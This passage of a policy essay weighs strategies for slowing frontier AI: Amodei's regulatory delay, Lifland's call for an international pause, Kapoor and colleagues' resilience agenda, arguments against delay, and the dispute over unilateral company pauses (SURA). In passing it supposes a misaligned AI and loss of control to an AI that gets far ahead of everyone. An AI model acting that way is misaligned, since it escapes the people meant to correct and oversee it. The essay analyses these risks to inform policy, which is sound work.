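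A five-month delay would shorten the three-year unprotected period in the first example only to about two years and seven months. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially and let the government block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Those powers could provide the rest of his extra year or two, but only if officials were willing to use them against some of the world's most valuable companies.

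### The AI Futures Project's case for an international deal

Lifland supports much of Amodei's programme, including compulsory risk assessments and independent evaluators inside companies, but thinks it falls far short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably can't gain the time alone, however carefully its companies behave.

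Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

The disagreement is largely about how fast the step risk falls. If safety work halves it every year, two years bring a 20% risk down to 5%, and Amodei's hoped-for delay is very valuable. If each year removes only a tenth of the risk, it is still about 16% after two years, and an international deal looks necessary even though it would be hard to get. Neither essay includes a measurement that would settle this. If both are guessing, Lifland's position is safer, because the United States could end a slowdown early if alignment turned out to be easy,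 but could not recover the years lost by not slowing down if it turned out to be hard. However, his position is much harder to carry out, and the pause could use up the American lead before talks produced anything.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the frontier. Because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, they think a policy that relies on aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands will leave people exposed. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want to make it central.

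They also believe that people and organisations change more slowly than AI models improve, and that this will limit how quickly AI affects society. That gives defenders some time even without a pause, though much less against criminals, who can start using a new tool without institutional approval. Slow institutions are also why D is so large. The formula supports Kapoor and colleagues here, since cutting a year from D protects people exactly as much as adding a year to P, and a government can speed up its own procurement without China's agreement.

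They accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving things as they are for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Their programme is strongest against misuse and weakest against loss of control, because the resilience of hospitals and banks would matter much less if an AI got far ahead of everyone else. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they have begun to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers by frontier AI agents, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. This is useful evidence about the models they tested but gives little assurance about next year's, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly.

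### The case against any delay

Some people think that any delay does more harm than good. Their best argument is that AI could save many lives. Amodei, who does want to slow down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year meant a year's delay in preventing even a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die.

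That is a serious loss, but it doesn't rule out every delay. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, without counting future generations. Even if a year's delay led to all 60 million deaths, it would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered that chance by about 0.7 points. The real death toll is probably far smaller, because new drugs must still pass clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI designs them. Opponents of delay are right only if the risk is very low or a pause would hardly reduce it.

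The economics writer Nicholas Decker comes close to this position. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He also argues that safety takes money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. If the leading companies paused now, trailing ones would catch up, and competition would push everyone towards riskier choices.

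This is a good argument against a pause by a few companies, but not against one that also binds their competitors. Three years is also a short time to prepare, because a defence that takes four years would not be ready for a danger that arrives in three.

### Spending a short lead early or late

If no general pause comes, a company that takes the danger seriously may still have a small lead over its competitors, which it can use to stop for a while. Scott Alexander's October 2026 post *Against SURA* argued against the growing demand that such companies stop at once (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). As Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen, a large share of the good outcomes come from worlds without one, and an early stop would ruin the careful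 companies' chances in those worlds.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the alternative. The careful companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release that AI just before less careful competitors catch up.

Saving the lead makes sense if a month of safety research is worth more later. Researchers would be studying almost the same system that they need to make safe, and stronger AI could help them do it. If a month of late research is worth w months of early research, then waiting is better when

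w × (lead left at the end) > lead available now

A company that has three months now but expects to have one left at the critical point needs w to be above 3. If it also has only an even chance of recognising that point soon enough, w must be above 6.

The lead may well shrink that much. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is in effect following such a plan and will probably have less than a month of lead time to use. A month is very little time to discover that an AI is misaligned, work out why, and retrain it.

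Racing can also leave everyone else less time to prepare, as when a company brings the critical point forward by six months to gain a two-month lead. Better AI may help researchers understand AI, but it does not do physical work such as installing air filters in schools. For slow physical defences like this, a month gained late is worth no more than a month gained early, so a race that shortens the total time is a loss.

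Buterin's own objection is both moral and practical. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that a plan to win the race because "we are the good guys" fails that test. Competitors who are just as sure of their good intentions will reason the same way, and all of them will speed up. In a reply that Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree to pause.

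The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes the most practical case for stopping early in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He proposes that one leading company stop its capability research on terms it sets for itself and move the staff to alignment and products. If this did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training, which limits what it can lose. A three-month trial with a one-in-eight chance of starting a two-year pause by everyone would delay everyone by three months on average, about as much time as the company risks losing. Those months would probably be worth more than the company's lead, because every defender could use them.

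Irving doubts that it is easier for a company to promise to pause if the others do than to start pausing. Under such a promise, each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do. Competitors can respond more easily to a pause that has already begun than to a promise.

Alexander's case for waiting is much stronger for a pause that governments can enforce. If governments control the chips, they can save the pause until the models are most worth studying, although they too might miss the right moment. A company, however, can lose its lead to a competitor at any time. If it is likely to lose that lead, it gives up little by trying Irving's pause first.

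### Whether delay and defence compete

Money is probably not the main conflict between a pause and defences. The $80 million a year that Fist and colleagues want for sequencing sewage and travellers' swabs is less than a hundredth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. A pause would free some engineers to repair software, as long as someone paid them to do it. Fitting clean air systems in a whole country's buildings would cost far more, but the money would come mostly from building budgets, which a pause need not affect.

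Political will is scarcer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction, which Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* describes as one version of a pause. Leicht calls pausing "bad policy and worse politics" and expects the bill's ban to crash the AI market. If he is right about the politics, a defence programme in the same bill could fail along with the ban, even though few people object to defences such as better ventilation. Kapoor and colleagues also complain that some of the industry's strongest critics treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe.

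However, governments neglect defences even where nobody proposes a pause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses ways to improve resilience without emergency powers, and why governments have been reluctant to invest in them. Dropping the demand for a pause would not remove that reluctance. Public alarm about AI can also help the case for both a pause and defences. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks most actions that help one plan in the dispute over SURA also help the other to some extent.

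Politicians may lose interest in defences once a pause has begun, so a legislature should fund them beforehand. If the pause is unpopular, the funding should be in a separate law so that it continues even if the pause ends early or never happens.
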